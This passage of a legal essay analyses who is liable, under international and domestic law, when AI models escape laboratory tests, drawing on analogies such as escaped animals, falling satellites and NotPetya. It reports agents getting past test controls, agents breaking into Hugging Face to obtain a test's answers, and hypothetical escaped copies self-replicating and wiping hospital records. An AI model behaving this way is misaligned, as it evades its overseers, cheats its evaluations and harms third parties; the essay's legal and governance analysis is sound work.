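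The staff of a military laboratory belong to an organ of the state, so the law attributes their official work to the state whether they are testing a weapon or firing it at someone. In 1985 rockets from a Swiss army exercise set fire to a forest in Liechtenstein. Switzerland was responsible for the rockets even though no one had meant to fire them at Liechtenstein, and it paid compensation.

But an engineer who starts a test is not attacking anyone, unlike a soldier who launches a loitering munition. The claimant therefore needs a rule that someone can break by running a test badly.

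The path from the test to the harm is also longer for an escaped model than it was for the Swiss rockets, which came down where the launch had sent them. The model has to find a flaw, reach other machines and copy itself, and months later it may do something unrelated to the test. The International Law Commission requires an event to be sufficiently connected to the state's conduct. That connection is closest while the system is still working on its task, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they had been set. It is weaker if a copy wipes a hospital's records to make room for itself, because that serves no purpose anyone at the laboratory had.

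How the system got out also matters. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses that no agent escaped a sandbox, or sealed test environment, in AISI's case, because AISI had deliberately turned on the internet connection. Running an agent with an open connection comes close to releasing it, while sealing the network is evidence that the operator decided not to release it. An operator that takes no precautions therefore looks more like someone who deployed the system. This approach creates a better incentive than the control tests, which reward operators for giving up control.

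### Failing to contain, warn or recapture

The more promising claim is that people at the laboratory failed to guard the model. The law treats an omission as conduct if the person had a duty to act, so this failure can be someone's conduct even if the copy's attack on the hospital is not.

Before the escape, the duty is to contain the system. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) calls testing a risk-bearing activity and predicts that disputes will depend on the records. Those records should show who authorised weaker safeguards, how staff tested the containment and what they were supposed to do about alerts.

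An escape doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a utility for installing software, which was the one narrow opening in the company's network. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the flaw to the old mine workings unknown to the mill owner in *Rylands v Fletcher*, and suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have found the flaw. The post adds that later escapes will be harder to excuse, because the companies now know more about what their models can do.

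A new duty can arise after the escape, even if the escape was nobody's fault. In 1980 a squatter, James Miller, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he had a duty to act once he knew about it. American civil law imposes a similar duty on anyone who realises, or should realise, that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm.

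On that principle, a developer that learns of a loose copy could not just wait. It could warn hosting companies and likely targets, publish details that would help others recognise the copy, cancel any passwords it had taken, and help to remove it. A developer that kept quiet to protect its reputation would know about the danger, which the operators in the 2026 cases mostly did not. Poor monitoring would not be a complete defence either, because the American rule also covers what the developer should have realised.

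### A different wrong

If the laboratory belongs to a state and the claim is based on omissions, the hospital's government is accusing that state of carelessness rather than of attacking a hospital. It would have to identify a duty and show what competent staff would have done, and it would lose if the laboratory's staff had done the same. It would also find it much harder to justify a military response.

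Causation is harder to prove as well. Gaeta notes that it is a particular problem with omissions, and gives this as one reason the Commission kept causation out of attribution. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia could have averted the killings. The hospital's government might likewise win a declaration but no compensation if better precautions would not have prevented the model's escape.

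A company whose carelessness let the copy escape could still owe the hospital its full loss if the court accepted that the carelessness caused it.

### Time and distance

The original escape is a but-for cause of any harm the copies do, whether the next day or ten years later, because none of them would exist without it. Courts therefore need something other than but-for causation to limit liability.

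*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a useful guide because it involved escapees who could choose what to do. Seven boys from a youth prison were working on an island in Poole Harbour under the supervision of three officers. One night, while the officers slept, the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owners a duty of care. The boys' free choices did not rule out such a duty, because the officers were supposed to guard against those choices.

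Lord Diplock confined the duty to people whose property was near the place of detention and likely to suffer while the boys were evading pursuit. The duty would not have covered a burglary the following year. On this reasoning, a laboratory is more likely to be liable to the owner of servers that a model hijacks to escape than to a hospital that a copy attacks months later. The comparison is imperfect because a network can leave a hospital on another continent as exposed as the company next door.

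If a criminal finds a copy of the system and gives it a new goal, a court will usually treat the criminal's deliberate act as the legal cause of what follows. A developer might argue that the copy's own decision should be treated the same way. This argument fails on the instrument view, because a tool cannot intervene between its user and the result. It is easier to make on the agent and new-category views, which treat the decision as the system's own act. Even on those views, a court could draw on *Dorset Yacht* to reject it.

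Over time, logs disappear and the time limits for bringing claims run out. In England, most negligence claims that do not involve personal injury expire no later than 15 years after the careless act, even if the damage has not happened by then. A developer that still knows how to find the copies but does nothing may be committing a new omission, so a claim based on the failure to recapture them could outlast one based on the original escape.

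### Escaped animals

Courts have long dealt with property that makes its own choices, such as animals. Setting a dog on someone can be battery, as a chapter on animals published by Oxford University Press notes, and the law then treats the bite as the owner's act. If the dog gets out by itself and bites someone, the owner has not attacked anyone but may still have to pay. A similar rule for AI systems would help the hospital, which would not have to show that the copy's act was anyone's conduct.

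Ownership of a wild animal can end when it escapes. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a dealer lost a sea lion after shipping it east from California, and sued for damages when the man who now had it refused to return it. The New York Appellate Term held that the dealer stopped owning the sea lion once it had escaped on its own and was free to go where it liked, even though sea lions did not live on the Atlantic coast. Courts treat domesticated animals differently. In *E. A. Stephens & Co. v. Albers*, a rancher shot a farmed fox that had escaped, and the Colorado court held that the breeder still owned the pelt.

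Under the UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971*, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not careless. After an escape, that person remains the keeper until someone else owns or possesses the animal. A person who catches it only to prevent damage or return it does not become its keeper. Without the rule on escapes, liability could end with ownership, just when the animal became most dangerous. The Act also binds the Crown, so a government laboratory that kept such an animal would be liable like any other keeper.

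Wild boar in New Hampshire are the closest parallel to copies that make more copies. Austin Corbin stocked a fenced park with boar from Germany, and from 1938 some of them escaped and bred. A 1949 state law, now in the New Hampshire General Court's *Running at Large* chapter, ordered whoever had introduced the boar to capture or exterminate the escaped animals "and their progeny" by the following April, or pay for the damage.

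Two landowners sued the park's owner over damage in 1954. In *King v. Blue Mountain Forest Association* (1956), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire let the claims proceed under that statute and under an older rule about trespassing livestock. Under the livestock rule, it did not matter whether a boar had escaped or been born outside, because the offspring also belonged to the park. But the court refused to adopt strict liability for wild animals in general.

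Escape has not ended the link between New Hampshire's feral boar and their owners. New Hampshire Fish and Game's *Feral Swine in New Hampshire* still describes the boar as escaped private property that people may hunt only with the owner's permission. Valley News (2025) reports that local hunters laughed when the state's Attorney General gave similar advice that year.

A legislature could write a similar rule for AI systems and their copies. Applying animal law by analogy is harder, partly because a copied system may change into something that behaves very differently, whereas a boar's offspring is still a boar. Strict liability for animals generally covers only the dangers typical of the kind. *Byram v. Main* quotes the example of a tame bear that escapes and falls asleep on a dark road. Its keeper is not strictly liable to a careful driver who hits it. Breaking into a hospital's systems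 is a typical danger of a model trained to hack, but share-price manipulation by one of its descendants may not be.

Possession is harder to apply to software than to an escaped tiger, because a developer still has its model after a copy gets out and may never have possessed the copy. If the Animals Act applied to software word for word and the copy was on a hijacked home computer, the computer's unwitting owner might count as the new keeper, and the laboratory might be released from responsibility. Identifying the source would also be harder than it was in New Hampshire, where only one park had imported wild boar.

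### Falling satellites

In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed just over C$6 million. According to *After the Fall*, the claim covered only the additional costs of the search and clean-up, without interest. Under a protocol published by the Government of Canada (1981), the Soviet Union paid C$3 million to settle the matter, without expressly admitting liability.

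Canada relied partly on the United Nations' *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* of 1972, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space object does on the ground. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. It remains a launching state even if it loses control of the object. It can reduce its liability by proving that the claimant was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage, but not by showing that its own engineers were careful.

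The claimant need not prove a wrong. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* makes the same point about the Outer Space Treaty, the earlier agreement that the Liability Convention developed. A similar treaty for AI could make a state liable when a system escaped from one of the state's laboratories, whatever the system did next. It could also cover private laboratories, as the Convention covers private launches from a state's territory.

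But an AI system, unlike a falling satellite, can choose its victims. It can also hide its origin, whereas a state usually knows whose satellite fell. The Convention covers a space object's component parts, but those are limited in number, while each copy of an AI system can make more copies. The Convention also defines damage as only death, injury, impaired health and the loss of or damage to property, so it would cover a patient's death more readily than a theft of data.

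The Convention also presupposes a launch, so accidents during tests are again hard to classify. In June 2024 the first stage of a Chinese company's Tianlong-3 rocket broke loose from its stand during an engine test, took off and crashed into nearby hills. No one was hurt. Had it landed in another country, lawyers would have had to decide whether a rocket that nobody meant to launch was a space object with a launching state. The Convention includes attempted launches, but the engineers were only trying to test the engines.

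### Malware that spreads too far

In 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malware that had spread by itself beyond its apparent target. It had entered Ukrainian computers in June 2017 through an update to an accounting program, then disabled systems around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denied involvement.

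The accusing governments blamed Russia for the damage outside Ukraine too, although the malware also hit Russian companies and its authors probably had little control over where it spread. This fits the judgment against Robert Morris, whose worm also did more than he wanted. People who deliberately release self-spreading code remain connected to what it does after they lose control. However, NotPetya is limited as legal authority because no international court has ruled on the governments' public accusations.

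The larger difference is that someone released NotPetya on purpose. Its code also did much the same thing wherever it spread, so each infection did what its makers had built it to do. An escaped AI system might attack one company, leave the next alone and later adopt a method its developer had never seen. Its attack on the hospital would be much weaker evidence of what the people who started it had decided.

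NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and then lost to thieves, who published it. When another attack used the same tool, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The Western governments that condemned NotPetya nevertheless blamed the state they thought had used the tool, not the agency that had failed to protect it. That result is harder to apply to an AI system that escapes from its thief, because the system could act without anyone using it, which EternalBlue could not do.

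### The hospital's claim in five variants

Suppose a copy of an AI system is running on foreign servers where no one who made or deployed it can stop it. It wipes a hospital's records to free up disk space, and a patient dies. Whether anyone is legally responsible for this depends on how the copy got there.

| Variant | Is there conduct, and whose? | Main rule | What is left if that claim fails |
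|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a military laboratory | Yes. The state ran the test and may have failed to contain the system or warn others. | Article 4 of the ILC Articles, or Article 7 if staff disobeyed orders, plus a breached obligation | A payment without admission of liability |
| Escape from a private laboratory | Yes. The company ran the test and may have made the same mistakes. They are not normally the state's conduct. | Negligence | Insurance, and any separate duty of the company's home state |
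| Theft, then loss of control | Yes. The thief took and started the system. The developer may have guarded it badly. | Criminal and civil law for the thief, Article 4 or 8 if the thief worked for a state, negligence for the developer | Public compensation, and action against the copy |
| Openly released model, run by persons unknown | Yes. Unknown people ran it, and the developer released it. | Criminal, civil or state responsibility for the users once someone identifies them, negligence or product liability for the developer | Investigation, and duties of the states where it runs |
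| Altered descendant, years later | There was conduct at the start, but probably none that a court can connect to the attack. | Negligence in theory, subject to causation and time limits | Public compensation, and any law covering descendants |

In the military case, it is easy to show that the state acted but harder to show which obligation it broke. The hospital's government could bring the claim. The patient's family might try a domestic court, but foreign states are usually immune there. Britain makes an exception for death and personal injury caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom. UK Human Rights Blog cites *Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia*, a 2026 decision that held Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately putting spyware on a critic's phones. If a foreign laboratory failed to secure its network, that omission happened abroad, so the family might need to persuade the court that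 the copy's activity in Britain was the state's own act, as the agent view holds.

A private laboratory has no such immunity, so the family could sue it for negligence. Their best evidence would be earlier warnings, as in OpenAI's case. A contract claim is less likely to help. Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate basis for a claim when an agent misuses the platform, but if a copy has opened accounts under invented names, there is no obvious person to sue.

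In the theft case, the thief's decision to run the system is a deployment, even if the thief loses control an hour later. If the thief was a foreign intelligence officer, Article 4 makes that deployment the foreign state's conduct. The developer has a good argument that the thief's deliberate act broke the chain of causation, unless the developer should have guarded against that kind of theft. A company that leaves a powerful hacking model poorly protected will struggle to argue that its theft was unforeseeable. Under the Animals Act, the owner of a stolen tiger appears to remain its keeper alongside the thief, but no equivalent rule exists for software.

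With an openly released model, the main problem is proof. Somebody ran the model, and that person's conduct may be plain, but a claimant cannot attribute it to a state or a company without knowing who the person was. The developer can say that it never ran the copy that did the harm, but it chose to release the model, so it cannot say that it tried to contain it, as a laboratory whose system escaped might. A court would probably ask what the developer knew about the model's dangers at release and whether it could have reduced them, since the developer cannot recall the model afterwards.

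With the altered descendant, the hospital may not be able to identify even the original developer. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent may be built on open-source code from contributors worldwide, possibly none of whom made or intended the final system. Gaeta mentions Guarino's 2013 proposal to require signatures or watermarks in the code of military agents. These would help to trace a copy, but a copy that can rewrite its own code might remove them. Even if the hospital traced the system to its developer, the developer could argue that later changes caused the attack and that the time for suing had passed. A statute like New Hampshire's could rule out both arguments by making the developer liable for descendants however much they had changed and by setting a long time limit. It would not help a hospital that could not identify the developer.

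## What must and may states do about a system whose acts are no one's?

If a copy of an AI system attacks a hospital, the hospital may still find out where the copy is running even if it cannot find out who built it. International law obliges the government of the country where the computers are located to take reasonable steps against serious harm to others from its territory. The government of the laboratory's country has a similar duty, which begins before any system escapes. Lawyers call this level of care "due diligence".

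If the host government does nothing about the copy, or has not noticed it, the hospital's government may want to disable it. That means interfering with computers in another country, which the law allows only in narrow circumstances.

### A failure by officials

The duty grew out of disputes over territory and pollution. In *Island of Palmas* (1928), the arbitrator Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive power over its territory obliges it to protect other states' rights there. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), the tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage that sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia did to crops and trees in Washington State. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises the ruling as meaning that no state may use its territory,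 or permit its use, to cause significant injury in another.

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly permit the use of its territory for acts that infringe other states' rights. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that Albania must have known about them.

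An escaped AI system could leave a claimant in Britain's position, with serious damage and no proven author. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, explain why this need not defeat the claim. The victim is complaining about an omission, such as parliament's failure to pass a law or the police's failure to act on a warning. The officials who should have acted belong to the state, so their inaction is the state's conduct under the ordinary rules, and nobody has to decide whose act the cyber operation was.

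Schmid and Erceiş compared governments' published positions on cyber operations and found that some treat due diligence as a separate framework for cases where state responsibility cannot be established. They are right to reject this view, because a state that fails in due diligence has committed a wrong of its own.

The International Court applied the same reasoning to climate change in July 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes the Court's example of a state that has not passed the laws needed to limit private companies' emissions. By analogy, a government that let laboratories test hacking models without containment rules could be in breach through its own inaction, even if no court ever decided whose act a break-in was.

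### Whether anyone has to be using the system

Some versions of the duty seem to assume a human wrongdoer. In 2021 a UN group of government experts wrote that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor to use ICTs" (information and communications technologies) on its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts. Read literally, this seems not to cover an escaped system, which nobody is using. But a literal reading would also leave out much of what the experts were worried about, because a private hacker does not, strictly speaking, commit an internationally wrongful act.

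The *Corfu Channel* rule is wider. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, note that it covers harmful acts that are not attributable to any state, including those of private people. A host government could still object that a machine's behaviour is not an "act".

That objection fails against a second rule, the no-harm principle, which requires states to prevent significant cross-border harm as far as they feasibly can, even when the activity that causes it is lawful. Coco and Dias argue that states must guard against harm from AI regardless of who causes it, including harm from errors and malfunctions. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* takes a similar view of AI agents but says only that international law "arguably" imposes the duty. That caution is reasonable because no international court has considered a case of this kind.

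The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, a separate text from the ILC Articles, apply the no-harm principle to hazardous "activities". A laboratory's testing programme is plainly an activity, but a copy of the system running on hijacked home computers in a third country is harder to call one, because nobody there is conducting it.

National courts have dealt with a comparable gap. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), lightning set fire to a gum tree on a farm in Western Australia. The farmer had the tree cut down but left it to burn out, and the wind carried the fire to his neighbours' land. The court held him liable even though he had not started the fire, because he knew about the danger and could have dealt with it. In deciding what he should have done, the court partly considered his own resources.

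International law has no equally clear precedent, but its conditions are similar. According to UNIDIR, due diligence depends in practice on whether the state has power over the source of the risk and whether it knows of or anticipates the risk. Neither condition refers to a human wrongdoer, so the better view is that a state can owe this duty even when no human wrongdoer is behind the harm.

### What a government has to know

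A state breaks the *Corfu Channel* rule only if it knew about a danger on its territory or circumstances show that it should have known. The UN experts were more lenient in 2021, saying that a state should act once it is aware of the harmful activity or someone has notified it in good faith, and that it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. A government with a hidden copy in one of its data centres would therefore usually commit no wrong until someone told it about the copy.

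The reach of "should have known" is unsettled. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, urged his colleagues to examine the phrase more closely and argued that better technology raises the standard for what a state ought to know. On that view, a country whose agencies routinely scan its networks for malware would find it harder to plead ignorance than one without such agencies.

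The knowledge requirement is easier to meet for the laboratory's home state, because a risk can be enough to trigger the no-harm principle. The Commission's commentary on prevention expects states to keep up with scientific and technological developments. In 2021, Coco and Dias thought AI's failures in situations outside its training were already so well documented that states could be presumed to know about them. Since the disclosures of summer 2026, governments that host leading developers also know that models under test can get past their controls and attack third parties. No model has escaped for good, but a government's duty can begin before one does.

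### How much care is enough

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice repeated that due diligence requires states to use all means reasonably available to them, but does not require them to succeed. The Court said this can involve taking precautions that account for science and international standards, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states. A government must enforce its rules vigilantly as well as pass them.

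States must take more care when the possible harm is greater. The Commission's articles on prevention cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disaster. Coco and Dias infer that states must take the "utmost care" with the most dangerous uses, such as AI that controls nuclear facilities, however small the chance of error. Taken literally, this could rule out almost any use of AI there, but they propose more ordinary measures: impact assessments, testing, training, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. For tests like those of 2026, such measures might include checking that a supposedly closed network is closed and stopping a run when an alert sounds.

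The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the risk was scientifically beyond dispute. It relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and no comparable body of work yet exists for escaped AI systems. The UN has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and a court could eventually rely on its assessments in the same way. Until then, a government could respond to a claim by pointing to disagreement among experts, although the developers' own incident reports weaken that argument.

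What a state must do also depends on its capacity, so a rich state that hosts several leading laboratories must do more than a poor one where a copy of the system has rented a server. Coco and Dias add that even a poor state must acquire at least minimal government machinery. The International Court treats cooperation as a duty in environmental law, and Oyarzábal thinks cooperation could help states that cannot meet the standard on their own.

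Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, would go further and make due diligence a continuous duty to anticipate risk. States would have to assess high-impact AI systems in advance, share information and accept joint oversight. Sayapin is proposing new law, but the Court's list for environmental harm already includes risk assessment and notification. Joint oversight would be the larger change, because a state can currently do its own assessment and keep foreign inspectors out.

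### Where the duty runs out

If a government has sensible rules and enforces them, but a model still escapes through a flaw that nobody could have found, the government has done its best and owes nothing under this duty. Gupta accepts this in Verfassungsblog, though he thinks a state would at least have to show that it had some domestic regulation.

A negligent government may also avoid responsibility through luck because, as Coco and Dias explain, a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* rule only if the harm happens. Even then, compensation requires proof of causation. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* reports that the Court's climate opinion did not require causation for responsibility but did require a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" for reparation. A hospital's government could therefore prove another state responsible and still receive no compensation,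 as Bosnia did over Srebrenica.

The Commission's articles on prevention also cover only harm through "physical consequences". The death of a patient may qualify, but a theft of data probably does not. Coco and Dias reply that the Commission drew this limit for practical reasons and that states have recognised non-physical harm in other settings, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples show that the recoverable loss need not be physical, but they are weaker evidence about events entirely inside computers. Coco and Dias also cite a better example, Article 38 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which obliges members to try to prevent electrical installations from disrupting other members' telecommunications.

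Governments disagree about whether any general duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. The final report of the UN OEWG, the working group on digital security that finished in 2025, repeats that the UN's norms on the subject are voluntary. According to Coco and Dias, Finland, France and the Netherlands have each called due diligence both a principle and an obligation. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* describes differences between European and Chinese views. Coco and Dias think the label matters less than the content, because many separate rules already require states to prevent particular harms. These rules help a claimant who can find a suitable one, but nobody wrote them with escaped software in mind.

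The International Law Commission may clarify some of this. Its *Due diligence in international law* (2025) records that it took up the topic that year and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work. In a lecture summarised by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the climate opinion had opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had left due diligence as a standard that applies only where another rule requires it. If such a system harmed a hospital, the hospital's government would much prefer a general duty, because it could then sue without finding a specialised treaty.

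A state might also plead *force majeure* under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, which requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible. Gupta lists this plea among the weaknesses of relying on due diligence, but it would rarely change the result. If the state did everything it reasonably could, it has not breached its duty of due diligence and needs no excuse. If it did not try, the plea fails because the system's escape did not make trying impossible. The plea would matter if, for example, an earthquake had put the state's cyber agency out of action on the day the warning arrived.

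*Force majeure* is more useful against duties that make no such allowance for effort. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, Schmitt (2020) argues that a state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to, for instance when software meant for spying unexpectedly damages the target. A state whose military model escaped and did similar damage might say it could not have stopped the model. But Article 23 denies this plea to a state that caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a state that tests a model's hacking skills with the model's safeguards off will find it hard to deny having done so.

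### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that what people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also have procedures for identifying and reducing risks. Gupta notes that the treaty's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment, so it includes fully autonomous systems.

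The convention has wide exemptions. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The tests of summer 2026 might not be exempt as research, since several models obtained strangers' credentials or private data. A military laboratory's tests would still be exempt, whatever their effects.

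A party can apply the convention's rules to private companies or choose other suitable measures. The convention therefore gives a claimant some evidence of what a careful government does, but it contains no rule that would let a hospital's government claim compensation from another state.

### Acting against the system itself

If diligence fails or comes too late, a state can always defend its own networks and take unfriendly but lawful steps against another state, known as retorsion, such as expelling diplomats. Neither requires a legal excuse, but breaking into computers abroad usually does. A government has three main excuses to consider.

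Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop or repair a wrong. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, sets out the conditions. The measures must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must not involve force. The injured state must always call on the other state to comply first. Unless the matter is urgent, it must also announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate.

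A countermeasure requires, above all, a wrong by a state. An escaped system's attack is not one unless a court can attribute it to a state. Schmitt writes that an injured state may be able to direct a countermeasure at a private attacker if the host state has breached its duty of due diligence. The same reasoning should cover a system that nobody controls, so the host's failure could give the injured state both a claim and a right to take countermeasures.

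A state that misjudges the situation does so at its own risk, according to the Commission and most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts. Schmitt agrees, because otherwise the innocent state would bear the consequences of the mistake.

States may use force in self-defence only in response to an "armed attack", and Article 51 of the UN Charter does not specify who the attacker must be. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court referred to an attack by one state against another, and it took a similar position in 2005. Stroppa lists Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States as accepting self-defence in cyberspace against groups not acting for a state. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would allow it on the territory of a host state that is unable or unwilling to stop the attack. France maintains that a state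 must be behind the attack, directly or indirectly.

Even the wider view is about groups of people. A government that invoked it against an escaped system would have to argue that there can be an armed attack without an attacker. It could point out that Article 51 exists to protect the victim, who is in the same danger either way. But in *Oil Platforms* (2003) the Court gave weight to whether Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American ships, and there may be no one behind an escaped system whose intention a court could examine. The harm would also have to be grave, and Stroppa reports that when she wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly described a cyber operation as reaching this threshold. An escaped system that was killing many people would be a strong case for changing the law, but one that was only copying files would not qualify on any view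 except perhaps the American one, which treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack.

Necessity is the excuse that best fits a state's response to a system whose acts are no one's. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. Schmitt points out that a state can plead necessity without knowing who caused the peril, and that the peril need not come from a wrongful act.

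The Commission's commentary gives an example that involves no attacker. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. A stranded tanker somewhat resembles an escaped AI system, because the danger was real whether or not anyone was to blame. But the tanker was in international waters, whereas an escaped system is likely to be on computers inside another state.

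A state also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. In *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube, citing environmental dangers. The International Court rejected its plea of necessity, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation "by act or omission". A state that let a model escape from its own laboratory will therefore often have the weakest claim to act alone, even though it knows most about how to disable the model.

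### A copy in a Swiss data centre

Suppose an escaped system is wiping patient records in several Dutch hospitals. Dutch investigators trace the commands to rented servers in a Swiss data centre. A private American laboratory built the system, and the Swiss government does not know it is there. The Dutch cyber agency has found a way to shut the system down remotely.

The Dutch and Swiss governments both accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, according to Schmitt. (Britain said in 2018 that it was not, so a British agency might think it needed no excuse for a limited intrusion.) Schmitt thinks an operation violates sovereignty if it does enough damage or takes over another state's governmental functions. Shutting down someone else's program on Swiss servers plausibly takes over a governmental function, since it is something the police might do with a court order. The Dutch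 therefore need Swiss consent or one of the three excuses.

The obvious step is to call the Swiss government. If the Swiss agree to the operation, the Dutch violate nothing, and if they prefer to seize the servers themselves, the problem may be over within hours. The call also puts the Swiss government on notice. If it then does nothing, it is likely to be in breach of its duty of due diligence, at least on the view that this duty binds states in cyberspace.

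If the Dutch act without calling Switzerland first, they cannot justify this as a countermeasure, because Switzerland did not know about the system and has done nothing wrong. If the damage so far is lost records and cancelled operations, it is probably not an armed attack. Even on the broadest theory of self-defence, Switzerland is not "unable or unwilling" to stop a system that nobody has told it about. The Dutch cannot plead necessity either, because they could have dealt with the danger by calling.

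The answer changes if the system reaches the equipment in an intensive-care ward and the Swiss authorities do not answer. Patients' lives are an essential interest, the peril is immediate, and a remote shutdown may be the only way to avert it in time. The Dutch would still have to be careful not to seriously impair Swiss interests, as they could by disabling a whole data centre that also processes Swiss hospital data or payments. Schmitt warns that a state cannot excuse such effects by saying that it did not foresee them. The Dutch must also be confident that the shutdown will help. If identical copies in five other countries can take over at once, disabling the Swiss one may not avert the danger, and disabling each of the others would need its own justification.

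If the Dutch warn the Swiss and the Swiss ignore them, the Dutch may take countermeasures. The agency should then suspend the system and preserve its files instead of erasing them, because countermeasures should be reversible where possible. A preserved copy would also be valuable evidence of where the system came from.

If the Swiss try hard but fail to remove the system, they have met their obligation. The Dutch then may not take countermeasures, even though the system is doing as much damage as before. They can ask again for Swiss consent, which a government that has tried and failed will probably give, or rely on necessity if the danger is serious enough. A victim therefore has more legal options against a careless host than against a careful one, which is odd but follows from treating countermeasures as a response to wrongdoing.

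If an American agency wanted to act, Switzerland could also oppose a plea of necessity by arguing that weak American regulation contributed to the escape. The Hungarian case confirms that an omission can count as a contribution. The escape alone should not prevent the plea, because the private laboratory's carelessness is not the conduct of the United States.

Governments may want their own AI systems to make these decisions, because an escaped system could act faster than officials can consult each other. Stroppa thinks that software lacks the judgement to decide whether a state has committed a wrong or whether a response is proportionate. She wrote before the current models, which may be better at this than she expected. Her legal point still applies, however good they are. A state that switches on an automated defence bears the risk that it will attack the wrong country's servers.

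### Paying without a wrong

In the Swiss case, the Dutch hospitals may have lost their records even if everyone behaved well. A rule that made states pay without proof of a wrong would help the hospitals, and international lawyers have discussed such rules for decades.

In Coco and Dias's account of existing law, the state of origin breaches the no-harm principle only when harm has happened and it has failed to compensate the victim. This would make payment the core of the duty, even where the state had been careful. That account is hard to reconcile with the International Court's climate opinion, which describes the duty to prevent environmental harm as one of due diligence that a state can meet even if the harm occurs. Oyarzábal asks the Commission to separate these ideas, treating no harm as the general foundation, prevention as its elaboration in environmental law, and due diligence as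 the standard for judging compliance.

The Commission preferred to put the cost on operators. Its 2006 principles on hazardous activities recommend that states ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims abroad. They suggest making the operator liable without proof of fault, requiring it to carry insurance, and providing further money if the insurance runs out. The principles are not binding, and they would need some adaptation for AI systems because, like the articles on prevention they build on, they focus on physical consequences.

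Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war that their autonomous weapons commit. States have not adopted the idea. It would cover only a state's own weapons, but the systems now most likely to escape belong to private companies. The 1972 rule on falling satellites is a better model in this respect, because it makes states liable for private launches too.

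The treaties on nuclear accidents deal directly with loss of control. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable without proof of fault. If nuclear material is stolen, lost, jettisoned or abandoned, the convention allows claims over it for up to 20 years afterward. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would remain liable after losing control of its model.

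A treaty on escaped AI systems would first have to specify which state is liable. That could be the state where the system was running when it escaped, the state where the developer is headquartered, or both. A state that merely hosts a copy should probably owe only reasonable efforts, since it had no part in building the system and may be a victim itself. Strict liability would also give host states a reason not to report copies they discovered.

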